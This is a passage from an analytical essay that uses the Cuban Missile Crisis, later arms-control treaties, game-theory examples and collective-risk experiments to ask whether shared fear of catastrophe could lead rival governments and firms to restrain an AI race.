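Of the four, the hotline has the clearest link to the crisis. Allison says that messages between the two leaders had taken 11 hours to arrive, long enough for a war to start while a peace offer was being translated. American negotiators had raised the idea of a direct link before, but both governments made it a priority only after the crisis. Allison, like many people, calls it a telephone, but it was a teletype that sent written text. As a communication channel, it was level 2 on the scale of commitments and did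 not limit what either government could build.

The test ban was a binding limit, and Kennedy prepared for it with a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963. He asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. The Soviet newspaper Izvestia printed the full text two days later, according to Realtime 1960s' *1960s Timeline* (2023). The Americans, Soviets and British finished negotiating the treaty on 25 July.

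### The case that fear was the cause

Kennedy and Khrushchev both linked the crisis to arms control. On 28 October, the day the crisis ended, they exchanged messages about disarmament. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Kennedy hoped for progress "as we step back from danger" and wanted to begin by banning nuclear tests and limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In December Khrushchev wrote that, with Cuba settled, ending nuclear tests was a far simpler question.

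Kennedy also had a good argument for changing course. If each crisis like Cuba carries a one-in-three chance of war, the chance of getting through three of them without war is about 30 percent, and the chance of getting through ten is under 2 percent. Allison believes that Kennedy reasoned this way and concluded that the superpowers had to avoid such confrontations altogether, even if that meant limiting themselves. More generally, in *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order*, Steven Miller credits the crises and near misses of the early Cold War with spurring decades of arms control.

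Several scholars have tried to explain how fear could have had this effect. In *The Shattered Crystal Ball*, the psychologist James Blight (1992) argues that Kennedy, Khrushchev and their advisers learned from being afraid. He says they became more careful because they could no longer foresee where their own moves would lead. Blight relied heavily on the memories of former officials, whom he and his colleagues brought together in the late 1980s. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, endorsed the book and said he remembered the fear well. But these men were recalling events from 25 years before, and they had an interest in saying the crisis had made them wiser.

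The political scientist Joseph Nye uses the term "nuclear learning" for the way governments gain new knowledge and gradually change what they think their interests are. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), he compared five areas of the nuclear relationship, including the control of weapons, their spread and the stability of the arms race, and found different degrees of learning in each. He drew on the history of the negotiations and on conversations with American officials and Soviet academics. In *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011), he says that large organisations tend to learn in jumps, after major events, and gives the Cuban Missile Crisis as a leading example.

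The same article contains evidence that fear alone was not enough. Khrushchev recalled that when he became party leader in 1953 and learned the facts about nuclear weapons, he could not sleep for several days. He decided that nobody could ever use them, but that the Soviet Union must still be prepared. Winston Churchill said in 1955 that the hydrogen bomb had revolutionised human affairs. Leaders on both sides had reached similar conclusions separately, but Nye thinks these parallel beliefs took more than two decades to produce formal cooperation.

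Cohen's version is the easiest to test. He starts from laboratory experiments in which people who had seen frightening images, such as snakes or the attacks of 11 September 2001, took fewer risks than people who had not. Fear hardly changes people's behaviour unless they believe they have some control over the danger. A leader in a nuclear crisis usually thinks his next decision could prevent a war, although he cannot be sure it will.

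Cohen then examines three leaders who took greater risks after their countries acquired nuclear weapons or the missiles to deliver them, but became more cautious after a nuclear crisis. Khrushchev gave up his ultimatums over West Berlin after Cuba. Mao Zedong feared a Soviet nuclear strike after border clashes in 1969, moved China's leaders out of Beijing and did not attack Soviet positions again. President Musharraf of Pakistan opened secret talks with India after a ten-month military standoff in 2001 and 2002. Cohen argues that the mere existence of nuclear weapons cannot explain this caution, since the weapons had been there for years and "a constant cannot explain variation". He also thinks the balance of forces changed too little to explain it. In a later article, *Fear and loathing*, he tested his ideas about Khrushchev and Mao against translated archival documents.

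Cohen admits that fear is difficult to measure, and he studies only three leaders. His cases suggest that frightened leaders avoid another confrontation, but they give much less support to the idea that such leaders limit their weapons. After 1969, China kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere for another 11 years, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. Pakistan has never joined and has continued to expand its arsenal. Of the three leaders, only Khrushchev signed a binding limit on nuclear weapons soon after being frightened, and only he had already spent years negotiating one.

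A near miss can also make governments less cautious. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Benoît Pelopidas argues that scholars and officials have become overconfident that leaders can control nuclear crises, and that this is particularly clear in France. Historians still disagree about whether luck or Kennedy's skill prevented a war in 1962. A government that credits only skill may conclude that it can manage the next crisis too. France, which took no part in the settlement, refused to sign the test ban and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974.

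### A treaty that was already close

Negotiations for a test ban began in Geneva in October 1958, four years before the crisis. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing from the end of that year until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. No near miss prompted this voluntary pause of nearly three years. Khrushchev (1962), in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, pointed out that nobody had signed an agreement to stop and that each government had made its own decision.

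Public alarm about fallout did much to prompt the test ban. After the Castle Bravo accident, scientists found that radioactive strontium from distant tests was getting into milk and children's bones. The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) that the resulting protest movement pushed reluctant governments towards a ban. Kennedy also cited fallout in a private letter (*Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*) on 8 October 1962, a week before he learned about the missiles in Cuba. He wrote that tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water increased fallout and were "the cause of grave concern to all peoples". A treaty that moved tests underground would largely address that concern, even if the arms race continued.

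The letters of that autumn also show that the two governments were close to an agreement. Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests* reports that in September 1961 Khrushchev rejected a ban on atmospheric tests and tied any end to testing to a German peace treaty and complete disarmament. A year later he had dropped those conditions. His letter of 28 September 1962 offered a treaty covering the atmosphere, space and the oceans if everyone also stopped underground tests for five years while negotiators worked on a permanent ban. Kennedy rejected the five-year condition but replied that they were "within striking distance" of a treaty on the other three environments. Fear of war over Cuba cannot explain this progress, because the crisis had not yet happened.

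### The dispute over inspections

The parties could enforce a ban on atmospheric tests without trusting each other, because an explosion in the open air releases radioactive debris that aircraft can collect hundreds of miles away. Khrushchev noted in September that the United States no longer insisted on international control for the three environments. Underground tests were harder to detect because a small one shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so instruments abroad could record the tremor without showing its cause. The United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites, but the Soviet government feared that the inspectors would be spies.

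Fear was not enough to overcome such a disagreement even in the winter of 1962, when the memory of Cuba was only weeks old. In December Khrushchev agreed to two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. He also accepted unmanned seismic stations, an idea that scientists had discussed at a Pugwash conference that September. But Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, answered that Moscow had already suggested "some time ago" that it might allow two or three, and that the United States needed between eight and ten. The United States had earlier asked for at least 12. Khrushchev thought an American negotiator had told a Soviet minister that two to four would be enough, but the negotiator denied this.

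The Americans later lowered their demand to seven inspections a year, but the Soviet government would not accept more than three. Both leaders had recently feared the deaths of 100 million people, yet they could not settle this difference. GCSP's *Fear as a Crisis-management Tool* (2023), in discussing the crisis, argues that fear alone cannot break a deadlock and that governments also need a minimum of trust. The negotiators of 1963 left out the part of the ban that required such trust instead of building it, so the treaty contains no inspections.

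Later agreements followed the same pattern. SALT I limited missile launchers because satellites could count silos in the ground and submarines under construction. Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. Both governments went on to fit several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals could grow within the limit.

### Arsenals after the crisis

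The numbers show how much the agreements left untouched. Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* gives the warhead figures for 1962, and the later Soviet figures are outside estimates.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads in October 1962 | about 27,000 | about 3,000 |
| Nuclear warheads in 1972 | about 26,500 | about 14,500 |
| Nuclear warheads in 1986 | about 23,000 | about 40,000 |
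| Nuclear tests before the test ban | about 330 | about 220 |
| Nuclear tests after the test ban | about 700 | about 490 |

Both governments carried out nuclear tests during the crisis, and the Soviet Union kept testing in the atmosphere until Christmas. After the treaty they moved their tests underground and conducted more than twice as many as before. The ban was a public-health success, since neither superpower tested in the atmosphere again, but their weapons designers could keep working. Khrushchev had warned Kennedy in September that a ban that allowed underground tests would create an illusion that the competition was ending while each side developed more destructive weapons.

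The crisis may even have encouraged the Soviet build-up. Khrushchev had backed down against an opponent with about nine times as many warheads, and a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. Moscow had already planned to build more missiles, so the crisis was probably not the main reason. Still, Soviet leaders could have been as frightened as Kennedy and concluded that they needed more missiles.

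In 1969 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser during the crisis, was still calling for the superpowers to limit an arms race he considered unprecedented in size and danger. Miller quotes his appeal to mark the start of the period in which serious limits developed. SALT I followed once the Soviet Union had caught up in missile launchers, so a freeze no longer meant accepting a permanent American lead. That timing fits strategic interest much better than it fits fear from a crisis ten years earlier.

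### A common interest in stopping others

The United States and the Soviet Union also wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, which would have given them a reason to cooperate even if neither had feared the other's missiles. West Germany is central to the historian Marc Trachtenberg's account in *A Constructed Peace* (1999). Moscow feared a German bomb more than almost anything else in Europe, and Washington came to accept that West Germany should not have one. Trachtenberg sees the test ban as part of a wider settlement, because signing it would make it harder for a country to develop its own bomb.

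The test-ban treaty was also aimed at China. By the summer of 1963 the Soviet Union and China were open rivals, and talks between their parties were failing in Moscow while the test ban was being agreed there. Kennedy told his negotiator to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop China's nuclear programme. China denounced the treaty, and tested its first bomb in October 1964. In *Back from the Brink*, an undergraduate thesis on Khrushchev's turn to arms control, Weil (2011) treats the quarrel with China, Soviet domestic politics and the nuclear balance as among the main alternatives to the theory that Khrushchev learned from experience.

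Allison links the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the crisis through Kennedy, who warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. Nuclear Policy 101 (2020) suggests that Kennedy meant this as a warning and should not be blamed for a wrong prediction. Documents listed in the Office of the Historian's *December 1962* show that within weeks of the crisis, American officials began drafting a declaration against transferring nuclear weapons. But the United Nations General Assembly had already called for a treaty on the subject in December 1961.

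The negotiations then took years, largely because the United States was considering a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germans would serve. The Soviet Union would not sign while that plan was under consideration, and progress came after the Americans abandoned it in the mid-1960s. Both governments made a real sacrifice by giving up the option of arming their allies with nuclear weapons. But they asked much more of other countries, and the treaty set no numerical limit on their own arsenals.

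Even both governments' caution about using nuclear weapons may have had causes other than fear. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, quoted in the notes to Nye's 1987 article, suspected that American restraint owed more to officials' moral scruples and concern for public opinion than to fear of escalation. His argument also covers the years before the crisis, when the United States did not use the bomb even though it had little to fear from Soviet retaliation.

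### A second test, from 1983 to 1987

Twenty years after the Cuban crisis, another frightening period came before another major treaty. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its commanders practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. Relations were already terrible. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes were about to arrive in West Germany. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack, and some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on alert. An American intelligence review concluded in 1990 that the exercise might have put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. But the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders never seriously expected an attack.

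President Reagan was also thinking about nuclear war that autumn. In October he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". A week after Able Archer he wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended one. In January 1984, having recognised the Soviets' fear as well as his own, he took a more conciliatory tone towards them in a speech.

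Four years later Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. It covered the Soviet SS-20s and the American Pershing IIs and ground-launched cruise missiles, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). The two governments destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. By the definition of restraint used here, this is stronger evidence than the test ban, because both sides gave up modern weapons that their armed forces wanted to keep. Conservatives attacked Reagan for it, and William Buckley's magazine called the treaty a "suicide pact", according to Allison.

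But the dates do not fit fear well as an explanation. Reagan had proposed eliminating these missiles, in what was called the zero option, in November 1981, two years before Able Archer. He had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. After the scare, the talks first collapsed, with Soviet negotiators walking out on 23 November 1983, when the new American missiles began to arrive in West Germany.

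The Soviet leadership changed between 1983 and 1987. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and accepted the zero option, which his predecessors had refused. Snyder (1988), in *The Gorbachev Revolution*, lists it among Gorbachev's "substantial concessions" to the West. The Soviet Union had to scrap about twice as many missiles as the United States. Gorbachev also stopped Soviet nuclear tests from 1985 to 1987 without an American promise to do the same, and let American scientists install seismic equipment near Soviet test sites, as the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control* describes. Earlier Soviet leaders had refused such close inspection for decades.

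Gorbachev had several reasons to behave differently. The arms race burdened a weak Soviet economy, and he believed that neither superpower could be secure unless the other was. Janice Gross Stein, in International Organization (1994), called him an "uncommitted thinker and motivated learner", someone without firm views on security who needed new answers. Fear was probably among his motives, especially after he saw how badly his government coped with radiation from the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986. But other Soviet leaders had lived through Able Archer and had not made his concessions.

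Reagan's change of mood still mattered. His government and Moscow agreed in January 1985 to reopen arms talks, two months before Gorbachev took office. If Reagan had still held the views he seemed to hold in 1981, he might have dismissed Gorbachev's concessions as a trick. Fear may have made Reagan willing to negotiate, but he had to wait for a Soviet leader who would accept his terms.

### Timing, speed or content

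Comparing the test ban of August 1963 with what the two leaders had discussed the previous autumn best shows what Cuba changed. The two versions are almost the same. Both cover the atmosphere, space and the oceans, and both rely on national instruments to detect cheating. The important difference is that Khrushchev dropped his demand for a five-year pause in underground testing, although in September 1962 he had called a treaty without one impossible to accept.

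Cohen counts this among the concessions that Khrushchev made because he had been frightened, and he may be right. But by then the Soviet Union had also completed the largest series of tests in its history, and Khrushchev had a new reason to cooperate with Washington against China. The crisis could also have helped win Senate approval for reasons other than fear. Kennedy had just forced Soviet missiles out of Cuba, so senators could less easily accuse him of weakness when he asked them to approve a treaty with Moscow. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

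The claim that fear sped up the treaty is weaker than it looks. In their letters before the crisis, when they had only the arms race to fear, Kennedy and Khrushchev were already aiming for an agreement by 1 January 1963. The treaty came seven months after that date. That was still only nine months after the crisis, which seems fast after years of stalemate, and diplomats often miss their targets, so the treaty might have come much later without the crisis.

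Fear most plausibly explains the timing of the 1963 agreements. It gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to return to unfinished negotiations, and it made a hotline urgent. It may also have persuaded Khrushchev to accept a more limited test ban than he wanted. Its influence on the 1968 and 1972 treaties was at most indirect. By then Kennedy was dead and Khrushchev had lost power, and their successors were bargaining over West Germany's place in NATO and the number of Soviet missiles.

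## When does shared fear make rivals cooperate?

Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared a nuclear war in October 1962, but a few weeks later they could not agree on how many inspections a test ban needed. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps explain why fear is only sometimes enough to make rivals hold back. A frightened government also has to consider what its rival will do and how much it would lose by falling behind.

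### A worked example

Suppose two rivals are developing a dangerous technology, and each must choose between holding back and racing. Leaving aside any catastrophe, each gets 6 points if both hold back. If both race, each gets 4, because they spend more and neither gains a lead. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets −2.

Each side would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. The probability of a catastrophe is p if both race, half of p if only one does, and zero if both hold. When p is 4 percent, for example, a lone racer has a 2 percent chance of losing 100 points. This expected loss of 2 points lowers its expected score from 10 points to 8. The table gives the results for three values of p.

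| | p = 4% | p = 10% | p = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 6 each | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races alone | 8 for the racer, −4 for the other | 5 for the racer, −7 for the other | 2.5 for the racer, −9.5 for the other |
| Both race | 0 each | −6 each | −11 each |
| Best choice if the rival holds | Race (8 beats 6) | Hold (6 beats 5) | Hold (6 beats 2.5) |
| Best choice if the rival races | Race (0 beats −4) | Race (−6 beats −7) | Hold (−9.5 beats −11) |

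At 4 percent the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held. Both race and get 0 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding. Both have reason to be afraid, but the danger is too small to outweigh the reward for racing alone. Promising to hold would achieve little, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

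At 10 percent, the two sides are in an assurance game, where each prefers to hold if it trusts the other to hold, and to race if it does not. A promise is more useful here because neither side wants to break it as long as it believes the other will keep it. At 15 percent, holding is best whatever the rival does, so the two sides do not need an agreement. The assurance game begins at 8 percent, and holding becomes the best choice regardless of the rival at 12 percent.

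Between those two points, the more a side fears catastrophe, the less it needs to trust the other. At 10 percent, a side should hold if it thinks the other is more likely than not to hold. At 9 percent it needs to be 75 percent sure, and at 11 percent only 25 percent sure.

Suppose one side believes that p is 4 percent, the other believes it is 10 percent, and each knows what the other believes. The less worried side will race whatever the other does. The more worried side knows this and races too, because holding would give it −7 and racing gives it −6. It would have held if its rival had shared its fear. Talking more about intentions would not help, since neither side has misunderstood the other. To change its choice, the less worried side would need to see evidence that the danger is greater than 8 percent or face some penalty for racing. This matters for AI because surveys show that even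 researchers in the field disagree widely about the odds of disaster.

The example is much simpler than a real rivalry. Each side chooses once, whereas rivals watch each other for years and can respond. It has only two players, treats each as a single mind and offers no middle option between stopping and going at full speed. The probabilities are fixed, although safety research might lower them. The numbers are also invented, and the results depend heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be. If a catastrophe took away 1,000 points instead of 100, the game would change at 0.8 and 1.2 percent. A leader who believes that AI has even a small chance of killing everyone should therefore be quite easy to persuade to hold back, unless he expects his rival to race or thinks that losing to the rival would be nearly as bad.

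### Experiments with shared danger

Researchers have tested parts of this reasoning with real money, mostly in games designed to imitate climate negotiations. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave €40 to each student in 30 groups of six. Over ten rounds, each player could pay up to €4 a round into a common fund. If a group collected €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing that money, depending on the group.

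A large shared danger made cooperation much more common. Five of the ten groups that faced a 90 percent risk reached the target, compared with one at 50 percent and none at 10 percent. A player who paid a fair share of the target, €20, kept the other €20 for certain if the group succeeded. At a 10 percent risk, a player who paid nothing could expect to keep €36 even if the group failed, so the students were sensible not to pay. At 90 percent the same player could expect only €4, yet half the groups still failed.

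Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to collect. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied what happens when people know there is a danger but not where it begins. They put 400 students into groups of ten and let each student buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each. Each chip bought earned every group member 5 cents. If the group bought too few, a catastrophe cost each member €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

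When the students knew that 150 chips would keep them safe, eight of ten groups avoided the catastrophe. In each of the other two, one person bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. When the size of the loss was uncertain but the threshold was still 150, all ten groups succeeded. In another version, a spinning wheel chose a threshold between 100 and 200 after the students had bought their chips. Nine of ten groups bought so few that catastrophe was certain, and the tenth still faced a 93 percent risk. The average group bought 77 chips, about half as many as groups that knew the threshold.

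An uncertain threshold has this effect because no single chip makes much difference. If safety requires exactly 150 chips and the group has 149, the last chip saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip in that range lowers the risk by one percentage point. The lower risk is worth 15 cents to the buyer, and every chip earns another 5 cents, but an expensive chip costs €1. The group as a whole gains €2 from the purchase, so everyone would like someone else to make it, and what was an assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

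In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg ran a second experiment to find the point at which cooperation fails. Their theory predicted that groups could succeed if the range of possible thresholds was less than about 16 chips wide. They compared five ranges, with 100 students in each.

| Possible threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
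|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to be safe had at least a 30 percent chance of being safe. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered the catastrophe. The column on pledges also gives reason to be cautious about voluntary commitments, because the students made generous pledges even when they did not keep them. In the 2012 experiment, average pledges were slightly higher when the threshold was uncertain than when it was known, and most players then bought less than they had promised.

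*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews this research and concludes that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold for catastrophe than when they face none. The added cooperation may still not be enough to keep them safe.

AI looks much more like the version with the spinning wheel, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quoted in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, compare AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which kills everyone. No climber knows which rung is the top.

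Governments could agree on a limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power. But crossing that limit would not itself cause a disaster, so they would need another way to enforce it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend the same approach for the climate and cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that haven't joined.

### From students to states

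The students in these games risked a few euros in a single session. They had equal amounts of money, knew the odds and could not hide what they had paid. None of them gained when another player lost, whereas a government that falls behind in AI may worry about what the country ahead will do with its advantage. The experiments are therefore better evidence about free-riding, in which people leave safety to others, than about racing. Their results probably overstate how readily military rivals would cooperate.

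Leaders also act for other people. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), players elected representatives to make payments for them and could vote them out after each game. Voters tended to choose selfish representatives, who paid little and left the fairer ones to make up almost all of the difference. The groups often reached their targets anyway, but this kind of bargaining depends on someone being willing to contribute more than their share, which neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to do.

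Other differences make cooperation easier for states than for the students. States deal with each other for decades, employ experts to study the danger and can write treaties with inspections, none of which the students could do. The comparison between versions of the same game carries over best. Barrett and Dannenberg drew all their groups from the same student population and gave them the same money, and cooperation collapsed when they changed only what the players knew about the threshold.

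### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain level of skill and decides how careful to be. Being careful slows a team down, so a less skilled team can win by taking more risks, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. A team scores 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team's score depends on the level of enmity between them. At full enmity, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

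The model's main result is that the danger grows with enmity and, in most cases, with the number of teams. If skill varies as much as care does, and no team knows its own skill or its rivals', the model gives a 50 percent chance of disaster for two teams at full enmity and 80 percent for five. With two teams at half that enmity, the risk disappears, because neither team wants to win badly enough to cut corners.

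Knowing more about a rival can make disaster more likely. If the two teams at full enmity know exactly how skilled they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader who can see a rival close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. This would weaken the case for putting inspectors inside AI companies, but the result depends on each team making one decision that it cannot change.

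Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. Secrecy makes cheating more attractive, because a firm that can develop a system internally for a long time before its rival notices can build a lead before the rival responds. At moderate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay before the rival notices is short enough.

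The two firms in this model behave much like the rivals in the worked example. They race if the risk is low. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even when its rival does not. In between, both racing and pacing can last, and a firm that slows down alone may lose its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, a leader that slows down alone earns 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit, against 0.3448 if it keeps racing. Even this small difference is enough to make a purely profit-seeking firm race. Pacing can work even if the firms don't care about anyone else's survival, since the threat to their own profits can be enough.

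In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to governments considering a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically important work. Two of the researchers are from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a ban. The 2013 model assumed that a disaster could never be worse than the victory of a hated rival. Roussel and colleagues allow a disaster to be worse than defeat, in which case a moratorium may serve a government's own interests.

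The model can produce a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or a situation in which both governments pause without needing to trust each other. In a fourth case, the leading country is frightened enough to pause, but the one behind sees its chance and races. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because a government that races may be taking a serious risk for a prize that does not exist. In the student experiments, doubt about the point at which danger began had the opposite effect. A leader can have both doubts at once, so uncertainty about AI does not clearly favour either cooperation or racing.

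Other researchers disagree about what kind of game leaders are playing. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that governments should see it as an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. In its model, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether a player waits. A larger catastrophe does widen what the paper calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which rational players go ahead although they expect to lose by it.

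Fear could lose its effect if we changed the worked example so that a second racer added nothing to the danger created by the first. A government whose rival was racing would then face the same risk whether it raced or not, so it might as well compete for the prize, however likely catastrophe was. It would still hold back if its rival did, provided p was above 4 percent. Pessimists about cooperation therefore need to show that the rival is sure to race, or that winning is worth the risk even if the rival might hold back. These models can identify which beliefs matter, but they don't measure what any actual president or chief executive believes.

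### Why great powers have usually failed

In his dissertation, the political scientist Nathan Sears looked to history to explain why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against threats to all of humanity. A memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, summarizes the dissertation.

Sears built on securitisation theory, in which an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority persuades others that it threatens their survival and justifies exceptional measures. The threat is usually to a nation. Sears studied attempts to present an issue as a threat to all of humanity, which scholars call macrosecuritisation. He argued that these attempts succeed when the great powers agree about the threat, and fail when each power sees the issue mainly as a contest with the others.

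Sears's three detailed case studies were the attempt from 1942 to 1946 to bring atomic energy under international control, the negotiations for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He also considered a wider group of threats. In *Nathan Sears* (2023), Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, lists nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter among the issues on which Sears thought the great powers had agreed. The issues on which he thought they had failed to agree include atomic control, climate change, the abolition of nuclear weapons, biodiversity loss and AI.

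Sears thought the outcome depended on whether the balance of power was stable, which domestic groups had influence and an interest in the issue, and what leaders believed about the threat. In his account, when these conditions favour national security, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the danger to everyone. The atomic case fits this well, since in 1946 Washington and Moscow each wanted the other to take the first risk.

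The biological weapons case is less convincing as a success. The 1972 convention banned a whole class of weapons but had no inspection system. Belfield points out that the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also suggests that Sears overlooked a better example of agreement between great powers, the limits on missile defence. But the scientists who argued for those limits appealed to each country's own safety. If the limits count as a success, leaders do not always have to put humanity before the nation to cooperate.

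Leaders' decisions may also shape how they describe a threat. A president who has already chosen to build a weapon will naturally talk about it as a matter of national survival, so that choice could explain both the language and the failure to cooperate. This is hard to rule out with only three main cases.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears but puts more weight on disagreement about the danger. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, by the same author, Truman was only half persuaded in the 1940s that the bomb called for extraordinary measures, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments relied on nuclear weapons to prevent major wars and would have lost a lot by giving them up. On this account, 1946 was more like the example in which one side believes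 the risk is 4 percent and the other 10 than a case of two leaders who feared the bomb but feared each other more. If so, we can't learn much from it about the effects of shared fear, because Truman and Stalin did not really share one.

### Fear of the rival and fear of the technology

Sears's explanation still points to a serious objection to the idea that fear leads to restraint. Leaders may fear a technology and build it anyway because they fear their rival more, as Truman did when he approved the hydrogen bomb. If so, making leaders more frightened of AI will not slow them down.

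A recent experiment gives this objection some support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a race of at least five rounds between paired players. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and the unsafe move also paid more. Every unsafe move raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers expected fewer unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

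This second analysis was unplanned, and being behind had a less consistent effect than the opponent's last move. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when one person's recklessness could ruin both. But it suggests that people in a race pay more attention to their opponent than to the size of the risk.

The usual reply is that the two fears are separate, and that a government can keep one while acting on the other. In the worked example, fear of the technology raises p, while fear of the rival lowers the payoff for being left behind, which was −2. Suppose both sides believe p is 10 percent but now put that payoff at −20. They are still in an assurance game, because each prefers to hold if the other holds, but each must now be 95 percent sure that the other will hold, where 50 percent was enough before. If the payoff for being left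 behind is below −46, a side will race against a racing rival even if it believes catastrophe is certain when both race.

Fear of a rival therefore need not remove the common interest in holding back, but it makes trust much harder to establish. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that the more a rival's progress damages a firm's profits, the wider the range of risks at which racing and pacing can both last. History also supports the reply up to a point, since Washington and Moscow were still enemies when they signed the test ban and the ABM Treaty. Verification reduced the chance that either side would be left behind by surprise.

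AI may be a harder case, because the same belief can increase both fears. A leader who becomes convinced that AI is powerful enough to escape human control will probably also conclude that it is powerful enough to give a rival lasting dominance. In the example, this would raise p from 4 to 10 percent and lower the payoff for being left behind from −2 to −20. The prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game, but each government would hold back only if it were almost certain that the other would too. Both could therefore become much more alarmed about AI and still go on racing.

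Reducing the fear of being left behind would help. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that a country which races makes its opponents more likely to race too. If leaders accepted this, they could take AI's danger seriously without seeing every delay as a defeat. But a government that thinks it will be subjugated if it comes second will want strong evidence before changing its mind.

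Officials often express both fears together. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analyses 25 texts from government agencies, technical organisations and the media, and finds warnings about hostile countries alongside descriptions of AI as a risk to all humanity. One way to separate the fears is to ask whether a leader would still want to slow down if the rival disappeared. A leader who fears only the rival would have no reason to. Amodei earlier believed that a slowdown was impossible despite the danger, which is how someone in an assurance game would reason if he feared the technology and did not trust the other side.

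## Do the AI risk statements resemble the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash?

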